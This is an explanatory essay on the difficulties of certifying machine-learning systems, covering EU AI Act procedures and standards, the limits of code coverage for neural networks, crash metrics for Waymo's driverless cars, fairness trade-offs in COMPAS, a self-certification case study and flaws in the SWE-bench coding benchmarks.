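# Why AI certification may be hard: choosing metrics, testing opaque systems and handling change after approval

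## What a certificate claims, and how machine learning differs from other software

Certification is a procedure in which an assessor examines a product, process or service and gives written assurance that it meets specified requirements. People rely on it for things they cannot check themselves, such as an aircraft's flight controls or a pacemaker. Software has been certified for decades, and companies and regulators now want to extend the practice to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that steer cars, read medical scans, sort job applications or answer questions in ordinary language. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. The methods certifiers developed for other software suit such programs poorly. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge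 and colleagues, 2021) covers 217 papers on the problem from 2015 to 2020 and states that no certification method for machine-learning software yet existed. Standards bodies have been working on the problem since then, but most of that work is unfinished as of December 2026.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a statement by an assessor that an identified system meets stated requirements for a stated use. A complete one has six parts. For a pedestrian detector, the component of a driverless car that finds people in the camera image, an invented certificate might read like this:

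- System: detector D, software version 4.2.
- Requirement: the detector reports at least 99.9% of pedestrians before the car comes within 40 metres of them.
- Operating conditions: daylight, no snow or heavy rain, city streets in France with a speed limit of 50 km/h.
- Evidence: a test on 10,000 recorded encounters that the maker had never seen.
- Issuer: a named laboratory with no stake in the maker.
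- Validity: until 30 June 2029.

Each line of the certificate narrows its claim. The certificate covers one version of the software, so if the maker installs version 4.3 overnight, it no longer describes the cars on the road. This matters a good deal under type approval, which is permission for a design and covers every unit built or programmed to it, because a test of one car then has to stand for a hundred thousand. The requirement must be a statement that a test could show to be false, which "the detector is safe" is not. Operating conditions are the uses, places, users and inputs for which the issuer means the certificate to hold. If they include only daylight driving, the certificate gives no assurance about the detector at night, although it may work well in the dark. The evidence lets a reader judge how far to believe the rest, and the certificate has an expiry date because evidence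 becomes outdated.

European law requires much the same contents. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, provides for certificates from outside assessors. According to the European Commission's *Annex 7* page, a certificate must give the name and address of the provider (the company that puts the system on the market), the conclusions of the examination, any conditions on validity, and the data needed to identify the system. The Commission's *Article 44* page says a certificate lasts at most five years if the AI belongs to a regulated product such as a medical device, and at most four if it is a stand-alone system on the Act's list of sensitive uses. That is a long time for software that the provider may update every month. The provider can ask for an extension, which depends on a re-assessment.

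### Certifying an organisation, and certifying one's own work

Many companies that advertise certified AI hold a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work. An auditor who certifies a company to this standard checks, for instance, whether the company has and follows a procedure for assessing risks. The auditor does not measure how many pedestrians the company's detector misses, so a company could pass the audit and still sell a poor detector.

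Process certification is still useful because a sound process gives some reason to expect that the next version will get the same care, whereas a product test covers only one version. But the two support different claims, and the international standards for certifying organisations are further along than those for assessing AI systems themselves. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists ISO/IEC 42001 as published, along with ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42007, which will guide the design of assessment schemes for AI systems, was still in development in July 2026.

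Conformity assessment is the procedure, carried out by the maker or an outside body, that checks a product against legal requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes both forms under the AI Act. The provider can assess its own system internally under Annex VI, or a third party can assess it under Annex VII. This third party is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces how the procedure that the law assigns affects the requirements an assessment body must itself meet.

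The Act requires outside assessment less often than its reputation suggests. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the only stand-alone uses that notified bodies currently assess are biometric systems, such as face recognition, and not systems that rank job applicants or score borrowers. According to the same preamble, a product containing a high-risk AI system does not always have to go to a notified body. If the law for that product lets the manufacturer rely on recognised standards instead, the manufacturer may continue to do so. Tambon and colleagues define certification as requiring a third party, so a provider's assessment of its own system does not count. That assessment may be honest and competent, since the provider knows the system best, but the provider also has the strongest interest in a pass.

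### How engineers certify ordinary software

The method for certifying software whose failure can kill is old and fairly uniform. IEC 61508, first released around 1998, is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and DO-178C governs software on aircraft. All three grade a component by the harm its failure could cause and require more work for higher grades.

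The work starts with written requirements. An aircraft's landing-gear warning, for example, might be required to sound whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet, the landing gear is up and the crew has not silenced the warning. A programmer turns that requirement into code, and the developers keep a record linking it to the lines that implement it. The record must let them trace every requirement to its code and all code back to a requirement, so that they can see whether anything is missing. Code that has no requirement may make the aircraft do something nobody asked for, so the developers must justify it or remove it.

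Engineers then derive tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code they exercised. The most demanding measure in DO-178C is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The landing-gear warning depends on three conditions, which can combine in eight ways. Four tests are enough for MC/DC: one in which all three conditions hold and the warning sounds, and three in which a different condition fails each time and the warning stays off. A decision with ten conditions typically needs a minimum of eleven tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

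The method cannot correct a wrong requirement. If 500 feet is too low, software that meets the requirement will still warn too late. The method works well because the program's behaviour is set out in its code, where a person wrote each branch for a reason. Once every branch has a documented reason and a test that exercises it, there is little room for unintended behaviour.

### Why the method fails for a pedestrian detector

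A modern pedestrian detector is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum on. The network may have tens of millions of parameters. Developers set them by training the network on many images in which people have marked the pedestrians. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small changes to all the parameters to reduce the network's errors.

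The top-level requirement, to find the people near the road, is easy to write. The conventional method then needs someone to break it down until a programmer could code it. A high-definition colour image consists of about 6.2 million numbers, and the code would need a rule for which arrangements of them show a person. The rule would have to include someone in a wheelchair, someone pushing a bicycle, a child half hidden by a parked van and a man carrying a mattress on his head, but exclude a life-size model on a bus-stop poster. Nobody can write that rule down, so the developers turned to machine learning and use the collection of marked images instead. Tambon and colleagues conclude that a specification, which used to concern the code, must now also cover the data and the learning process. A collection of examples is a weak specification because it defines the right answer only for the cases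 it contains, and the network's output for all other cases depends on its training.

Tracing each part of the software to a requirement also fails for a neural network. Training fits all the parameters together, so no engineer chose the value of any single parameter, and that value doesn't correspond to a requirement. Developers can trace the program that does the multiplying and adding, but that program would be much the same whether the network looked for tumours or cats.

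Coverage is the most misleading of the three, because a neural network can score highly on it even when it performs badly. Processing a single photograph uses every layer and runs nearly every line of the arithmetic. The most common branch in such code sets negative values to zero, and it goes both ways many thousands of times for that one photograph. One test image can therefore bring the core of the detector close to full coverage, including MC/DC. Replacing all the trained parameters with random numbers would make the detector useless without lowering its coverage. Coverage is a fair guide to behaviour when the code determines it, but a neural network's behaviour depends largely on its trained parameters.

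So a detector can have no faults in its code and still miss a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 21448, the car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a malfunction. Tambon and colleagues credit it with the important insight that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it but not as they intended, though they find no strict criteria in it for the typical weaknesses of learned systems. They are also dissatisfied with the US Federal Aviation Administration's proposed Overarching Properties, which would replace the detailed objectives of DO-178C with three broad ones: that the defined behaviour is the desired behaviour, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. A learned system could in principle satisfy all three, but without a checklist an authority has little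 to enforce, and in 2021 few had adopted the approach. Portail Qualité still listed ISO/IEC TS 22440, a newer international series on functional safety and AI, as a draft in July 2026.

The old method is still useful for everything around the network, such as the code that reads the camera and applies the brakes, but it helps little with the network itself, which determines whether there is a person in the picture.

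### Three obstacles

Without a full requirement, an assessor needs a metric, a measured quantity that stands for a property such as safety or fairness, and a threshold, the value the metric must reach for approval. Metrics can be misleading. For example, two pedestrian detectors get the same score if each misses 1% of the video frames in which a pedestrian is visible. One misses single frames at random, and the next frame arrives a thirtieth of a second later, when a car at 50 km/h has moved less than half a metre. The other detects 99 out of 100 people in every frame but never detects the hundredth, who uses a wheelchair. A European technical report on AI conformity assessment, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, includes measurement and metrics among the technical challenges.

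Even once the metric is fixed, opacity and complexity make an AI system hard to test. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can usually find the lines responsible and work out which other cases they affect. When the detector misses someone, the engineer can examine only its parameters, which do not show whether the failure was isolated or one of many like it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says AI needs rules partly because it is often impossible to find out why a system made a particular decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, it treated a job applicant unfairly. Assessors fall back on black-box testing, which judges a system by its outputs alone and can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Some narrow properties of a network can be proved mathematically.

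Change after approval would be a problem even if the test were perfect. Retraining the detector to work better at night may change every parameter, including those its daytime performance depends on, so the maker cannot give the assessor a short list of changed lines to re-check. The streets also change. A detector trained on images from before electric scooters will encounter people who stand upright and move at 25 km/h. Regulators have begun to write rules for such changes. For example, the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan of future changes together with a medical device.

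### The law in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its assessment requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are either safety components of products that already need outside assessment under EU product law, or stand-alone systems for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, exam scoring or credit. Providers of stand-alone systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, and providers of systems in products from 2 August 2027. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

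These duties would not apply directly to the pedestrian detector in any case. Cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery are on a separate list of products that follow their own sector's law, and the EU is to write matching requirements into those laws.

Standards matter so much to the timetable because of their legal effect. The Act states its duties broadly. For example, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the detailed standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and that the law then automatically treats manufacturers who rely on it as compliant. Such a standard is called a harmonised standard. Without one, a provider must justify its own interpretation of "appropriately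 accurate".

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, records the delays. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date and then an extended one in August 2025. In October 2025 they took a step that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A draft that does well in public consultation may now skip the formal vote, and any comments wait for the next version. This speeds up publication but means publishing standards with known objections unresolved.

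By the Parliament's October count, only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, had come out. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes its subject as the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems, which makes it a process standard, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) ties it to Article 17 of the Act. A company that sells hiring software can now look up how the EU expects it to organise its work, but it still has no harmonised standard for measuring whether the software is biased.

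The others were at various stages when Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) took stock on 10 July:

| Subject of the draft standard | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management; cybersecurity; logging; taxonomy of computer-vision tasks | In public consultation |
| Accuracy of computer-vision systems | Consultation over, comments under review, new vote to follow |
| Bias; quality and governance of data | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

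In late October the Parliament's researchers still described everything except EN 18286 as under development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the large language models behind chatbots. It points their makers to a code of practice, which does not bring the same presumption of compliance. The drafting has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

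The Omnibus gives providers a reason to sell early. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the EU market before the duties begin may keep selling units of the same type and model without additional certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change after the duties begin triggers all of them, including conformity assessment.

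## Choosing the metrics and thresholds

The hypothetical certificate for the pedestrian detector requires it to report 99.9% of pedestrians in good time. Its writers had to decide which harm the certificate is about, which countable event stands in for that harm, what to compare the count with, whose results to average, and what value is good enough. Changing any of these decisions can change whether the same system passes, and later testing cannot correct a bad decision.

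Waymo is a useful example because it publishes both the crashes and the mileage of its driverless taxis. Its US competitors must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### From a harm to something countable

The gravest harm a car can do is to kill someone, and Waymo's record is still too short to measure that. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give a US average of about one death per 74 million miles. By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the safety page that Waymo maintains. At the national average, that distance would bring three or four deaths, and chance alone could easily halve or double so small a number. Waymo therefore publishes no separate result for deaths. It compares itself with human drivers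 on less severe events, which happen often enough to count:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The top row combines serious injuries with deaths because a car's score on serious injuries alone would improve if its crashes began to kill people instead of seriously injuring them.

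Milder events provide more data but are a weaker measure of safety. Until 2025, US rules made companies report a crash even when a driverless car had only scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The example is from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, so a crash rate that included all of these would largely measure minor damage.

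Injury counts and airbag deployments have different weaknesses as proxies. An injury enters the record only if someone reports it, and a taxi driving empty between fares has no occupants who could be injured. A Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Since the reduction is 82% on both measures, the lack of occupants on some trips probably explains little of it. When two proxies with unrelated flaws agree, they give a certifier stronger evidence than one alone.

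Comparing crashes with crashed vehicles can also make a safety metric misleading. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. If an analyst compares the operator's count per mile with the national number of crashes per mile, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver will look nearly 80% more dangerous.

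### Compared with which drivers

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It leaves out freeways, where its mileage is still small, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The US government estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

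Without that last correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report every alleged injury, but the 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may vary from city to city.

IIHS researchers addressed the same problem by removing from the driverless record every crash that a reasonable person would not have reported, instead of raising the human figure. They reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that 22% would have been reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of those crashes while driving about 50 million miles with no human driver. On this basis, they crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers and had 81% fewer injury crashes.

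The two injury figures, 82% and 81%, are close, and that is reassuring, because an outside body reached its figure with earlier data and a different correction. For single cities the results differ much more. The table compares the two analyses for the four cities that both cover:

| City | Injury crashes per million miles: human drivers | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo's analysis) | Difference in all crashes a driver would report (IIHS) |
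|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% | +4% |

San Francisco is the best of the four cities in Waymo's analysis and the second worst in the institute's. The two analyses cover different years and severities. Waymo's column counts injuries, while the institute's also includes crashes that only damaged property. The institute warns that its sample was small in Austin, where Waymo began limited driving in 2024.

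Much of the variation in Waymo's own results comes from the human drivers its cars are compared with. Its cars have injury crashes at similar rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, but San Francisco's human drivers have them at more than three times the rate of Phoenix's. Measured against Phoenix's drivers, the San Francisco taxis would have an advantage of 66% instead of 90%. That comparison would be unfair, because San Francisco's streets are probably harder to drive on. But if a certifier requires a percentage improvement on local drivers, a car can crash more often and still pass in a city with bad drivers. A fixed rate for all cities would avoid this, but it would ignore how difficult each city's streets are.

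Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute says the consistency across cities supports Waymo's conclusions, in a comment that Waymo (2026) published with its June update. The direction of the effect on injuries is consistent across cities, but the size of the benefit is much less consistent.

A stricter baseline would be a sober, attentive person in a new car. Nobody records how many miles people drive sober, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for sober drivers. Insurance data allow a comparison with new cars. In a study of 25 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, the taxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

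Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, describe a related problem they call a risk subsidy. Suppose a maker fits automatic emergency braking, which makes its cars much safer, and then adds a computer driver that is worse than a person. The fleet may still be safer than the average car on the road, even though each car in it would be safer with the computer driver switched off. Comparing the fleet with equally well-equipped cars, rather than with all vehicles, would reveal this. The Swiss Re result is therefore decent evidence that Waymo's advantage is not a risk subsidy, although recent models may not have all the equipment that Waymo's cars have. Road type can distort a baseline just as badly. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous class of road as on the safest.

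### Whose risk goes into the average

All these figures are forms of net risk, which is total harm divided by total miles. The case for judging driverless cars by net risk is strong. It includes harm to everyone, whoever was to blame, and an assessor can calculate it without guessing which situations will prove dangerous. Refusing to approve a car that would lower total harm also means more people get hurt. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same 271 million miles. The company also cites a RAND Corporation model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

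Koopman and Widen agree that a driverless car must be at least as safe overall as a human driver, but argue that this is not enough. They imagine a country where road deaths fall by half and every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would call those cars safe. Total deaths would have fallen, but risk would have shifted onto people who never chose it and are badly placed to avoid it.

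Their second objection is that courts judge negligence by what a driver did on one occasion, and someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian has done something the law would not excuse in a person, however safe the fleet is on average. Koopman and Widen also doubt that past averages predict future safety as well for computers as for people. Human drivers mostly fail one at a time, but a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights can affect hundreds of identical cars at once.

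Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so there is no sign that they have shifted risk from passengers onto any of these groups. But the categories are broad. The pedestrian figure is based on 7 crashes, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and 7 are too few to show whether children or wheelchair users fare worse than other pedestrians. Injury crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus, which Waymo's cars have done.

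Waymo is right to include crashes that were someone else's fault. Koopman and Widen describe an imaginary fleet that is rear-ended twice as often as human drivers, with the car behind blamed each time. A fault-based metric would give that fleet a perfect score, even if its cars caused the collisions by braking for no visible reason. Waymo's smallest significant reduction in injury crashes is in front-to-rear collisions, at 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections.

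In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman proposes several minimum requirements in place of one number. A car would have to be no worse than human drivers overall, put no identifiable group at substantially higher risk, obey traffic law except where a reasonable driver would not, and avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver does. It would have to meet all of these and some others, and exceeding one requirement could not make up for falling short on another. Koopman takes the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing, which means looking for an option that is acceptable on every count instead of the best on one.

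Such a rule can keep a car off the road that would have saved lives. Koopman accepts this, largely because the public will reject cars with a visible pattern of victims. A defender of net risk can reply that an assessor's job is to reduce harm, not to manage public opinion. But certifiers have a more practical reason to prefer several thresholds, because they have to decide before the cars are on the road in large numbers, when the net figure does not yet exist. They can check in advance, on a test track, whether a car stops at red lights. Waymo itself relies on a safety case, rather than its crash comparison, to decide that a new release is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable.

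Koopman would also rather count deaths per inhabitant than per mile, because cheap robotaxis may lead people to travel more, or to give up buses and trains, which are safer per passenger-mile than cars. With Waymo's present record, extra travel alone is unlikely to cancel the benefit. Its injury rate is 18% of the human rate, so it would have to add about four and a half new miles for every mile it took over from a human driver before injury crashes rose. The calculation is different for passengers who switch from trains, because trains are much safer than human-driven cars.

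### When two fair metrics conflict

A system can treat groups equally in several senses, but usually not in all of them at once. This complicates an obvious remedy for averages that can hide a badly served group, which is to require equal results for every group.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, since black and white defendants who received it reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that both findings could be correct, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that means the same for both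 will generally produce different error rates for each.

The proof uses four quantities, each of which an assessor calculates separately for each group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: among people the tool rates high-risk, the share who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate: among people who reoffend, the share the tool rated low-risk.
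- FPR, the false positive rate: among people who do not reoffend, the share the tool rated high-risk.

They obey the identity

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate can be derived by counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

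Now take two groups of 1,000 people, and a tool with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A, base rate 0.5 | Group B, base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 350 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Among people who do not reoffend, members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to be rated high-risk. This happens even though a high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups (equal PPV, Northpointe's criterion) and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each (equal FNR). A more accurate tool would lower both false positive rates, but the ratio would stay at four to one as long as PPV and FNR were each equal across the groups.

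The developer could instead set both error rates to 30% in both groups. Then the tool would flag 140 reoffenders and 240 other people in group B, so a high-risk rating would be right 37% of the time there and 70% in group A. Or the developer could keep the PPV at 0.7 and lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5%, but the tool would miss more than 80% of the reoffenders in that group. The conflict goes away only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives. In the COMPAS data, from Broward County in Florida, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

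A certifier cannot test whether a system "is fair to both groups" until the certifier, or the law behind the certificate, specifies which equality matters. Chouldechova is clear that fairness is a social and ethical concept, which statistics alone cannot settle. How the rating will be used is a better guide. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, it most directly wrongs people who would not have reoffended, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates. If it leads to a place on a support programme, the people who lose out are those wrongly rated low-risk. For hiring, the law may require selection at equal rates. The tool in the example fails this further criterion, since it flags half of group A and a fifth of group B. The certificate should name the criterion the certifier chose and report the results for the others.

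The base rate is also a measurement. If the police detect a larger share of the offences in one neighbourhood than in another, the recorded rates differ more than the true ones, and the error affects every metric that uses them.

### What value is good enough

Proposed safety thresholds for driverless cars vary widely. Koopman and Widen cite a RAND report that popularised the idea of deploying the cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. They also cite a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

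Whether Waymo's cars pass depends on both the metric and the threshold. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths is about one nineteenth of the human rate, and their rate of injury crashes is between a fifth and a sixth. On the institute's broader count of reportable crashes, their rate is about a third of the human rate. Waymo meets the 10% threshold on all three metrics, the fivefold threshold on only the first two, and the hundredfold threshold on none.

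A more principled method starts from the harm. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that minimum values must come from a risk analysis of the particular task, in which the assessor first decides how often a harm may happen and then works out the error rate that keeps it within that limit. Suppose a fleet with the invented pedestrian detector passes a billion pedestrians a year, and one missed pedestrian in 10,000 is injured, because most are out of the car's path or step aside. A detection rate of 99.9% then means a million misses and 100 injuries a year. If the authority will tolerate no more than 10 injuries, the threshold has to be 99.99%. The limit of 10 is still a value judgement, but this method makes it explicit, so people can debate it.

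While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Nessler and colleagues complained that the draft asked for a lot of documentation without setting any testable level of quality. One of them works for TÜV Austria, which sells certification, so they have an interest in mandatory testing. But their complaint also applies to the Act as adopted, because the harmonised standard on accuracy is unfinished.

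### One system, assessed twice

A team from Graz tested what happens when a developer has to choose metrics and thresholds without such a standard. The team used *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a long list of questions for developers and assessors from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The questions fall under six headings: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team applied them to a facial emotion recogniser from an art installation, in which a film changes depending on whether the viewer looks angry, afraid, calm or surprised.

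*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes the first attempt, which failed. The original developers had never defined a fairness metric or said which groups it should cover, and they had moved on, so nobody could supply this information. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports that the team then rebuilt the recogniser, assessed it again and improved it.

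The rebuilt original chose the right emotion 54% of the time. Guessing among four emotions would give about 25%, so this looks like a modest but real ability. While working through the catalogue's questions on reliability, the team also checked the recogniser's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which averaged 27%. They measured the spread of the probabilities using entropy, which for four options reaches its maximum of about 1.39 when all are equally likely. The recogniser scored 1.38. Its probabilities were so nearly equal that they were useless for telling a sure case from a doubtful one.

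The team could not answer the questions on fairness at first because the training images carried no information about age, sex or race. To check whether the 54% held for every group, it had to label the faces with another piece of software. Most of the faces turned out to be white and middle-aged.

After a redesign and training on more varied images, accuracy rose to 68% and average confidence to 79%. The team counted the higher confidence as a gain in reliability, but this is only partly right because the system went from underconfident to overconfident, with average confidence now 11 percentage points above accuracy. A threshold on the gap between confidence and accuracy would have detected both problems.

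The team assessed the new recogniser under two of the catalogue's six headings, reliability and fairness, and concluded that it met the requirements for both. It had set a minimum accuracy of 60% without explaining why. It also called a gap of nearly 8 percentage points between racial groups acceptable, without basing that limit on any harm the gap might cause. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 46%, below the overall minimum. The team accepted this because it could find no more images of old people and because they were not the installation's main audience. It said the gap would have to close before the recogniser could be certified for other uses.

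This decision is sensible for this use, since an elderly visitor whose face the system misreads sees a different film and isn't harmed. Using the catalogue, the team had to measure things it had missed and write down the results, but the team itself chose the acceptable gap, the minimum and which groups could fall below it. Autischer and colleagues had already noted that the catalogue gives little guidance on how to answer its questions. A maker assessing its own product could follow the catalogue faithfully and still set each threshold just below the score the product already had.

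### Models without a fixed use

The Graz team could judge its weak result for old people because it knew what the recogniser was for, but a general-purpose language model has no single purpose. The same model may write a wedding speech, summarise a hospital letter or tell someone whether a mushroom is edible. A factual error that is harmless in the speech could be fatal in the advice about the mushroom. The risk also depends on the user, since, as Nessler and colleagues point out, the people most likely to want a mushroom classifier cannot check its answers as a botanist could. A certifier who has only the model therefore cannot even choose which harm to focus on, and the later choices depend on that. The Graz team had this problem with the Fraunhofer catalogue, which cannot be used to assess a model without a surrounding system and use.

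Developers publish benchmark scores instead of measures of harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and its name often implies a much broader ability than its tasks test. The history of SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of how well AI writes software, shows why putting such a score in a certificate is risky.

The benchmark contains 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to fix the fault. Automatic tests, which the model cannot see, then check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works. Brand and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, conclude that the benchmark covers mostly simple bug fixes in familiar projects. Fixing such bugs is a useful skill, but only a small part of what people mean by software engineering.

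Passing the tests does not even guarantee an acceptable repair. The evaluation group METR asked people who maintain three of the projects to review AI-written changes, and the title of the resulting report states the outcome: METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the official version of the code.)

The tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and had three engineers check each problem, but it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from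 the problem description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests check for three faults but the description covers only one.

These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that hadn't been trained on the answers and failed all of these problems could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a higher score may be a bad sign, because a model trained on the answers can pass a test that requires a name the problem doesn't state. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. It then prompted GPT-5.2 and two competitors' models, and all three could reproduce some of the original human-written fixes or exact details of the problems. One could do this when given only a problem's identification number. The answers had been public for years and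 were in the models' training data.

A score also depends on how the tester sets up the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch improved the tools and limits it gave the models. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too, and warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail that includes the results of checks on the tasks, the hidden requirements in the tests, a search for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks, if one exists. A certifier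 could reasonably demand the same, especially since a maker with dozens of benchmarks to choose from can report only the flattering ones. But an audit trail only establishes how well the benchmark measures bug-fixing in Python, so it wouldn't help a certifier assess the harm a model might do in a hospital.

The usual reply is that a certificate for a general-purpose model doesn't have to cover every use. Nessler and colleagues argue that a certifier can restrict the certificate to a named use, describe the inputs precisely enough to sample them at random, and test the model on those samples. They suggest, for example, that a certifier could certify a chatbot for answering typical opening questions.

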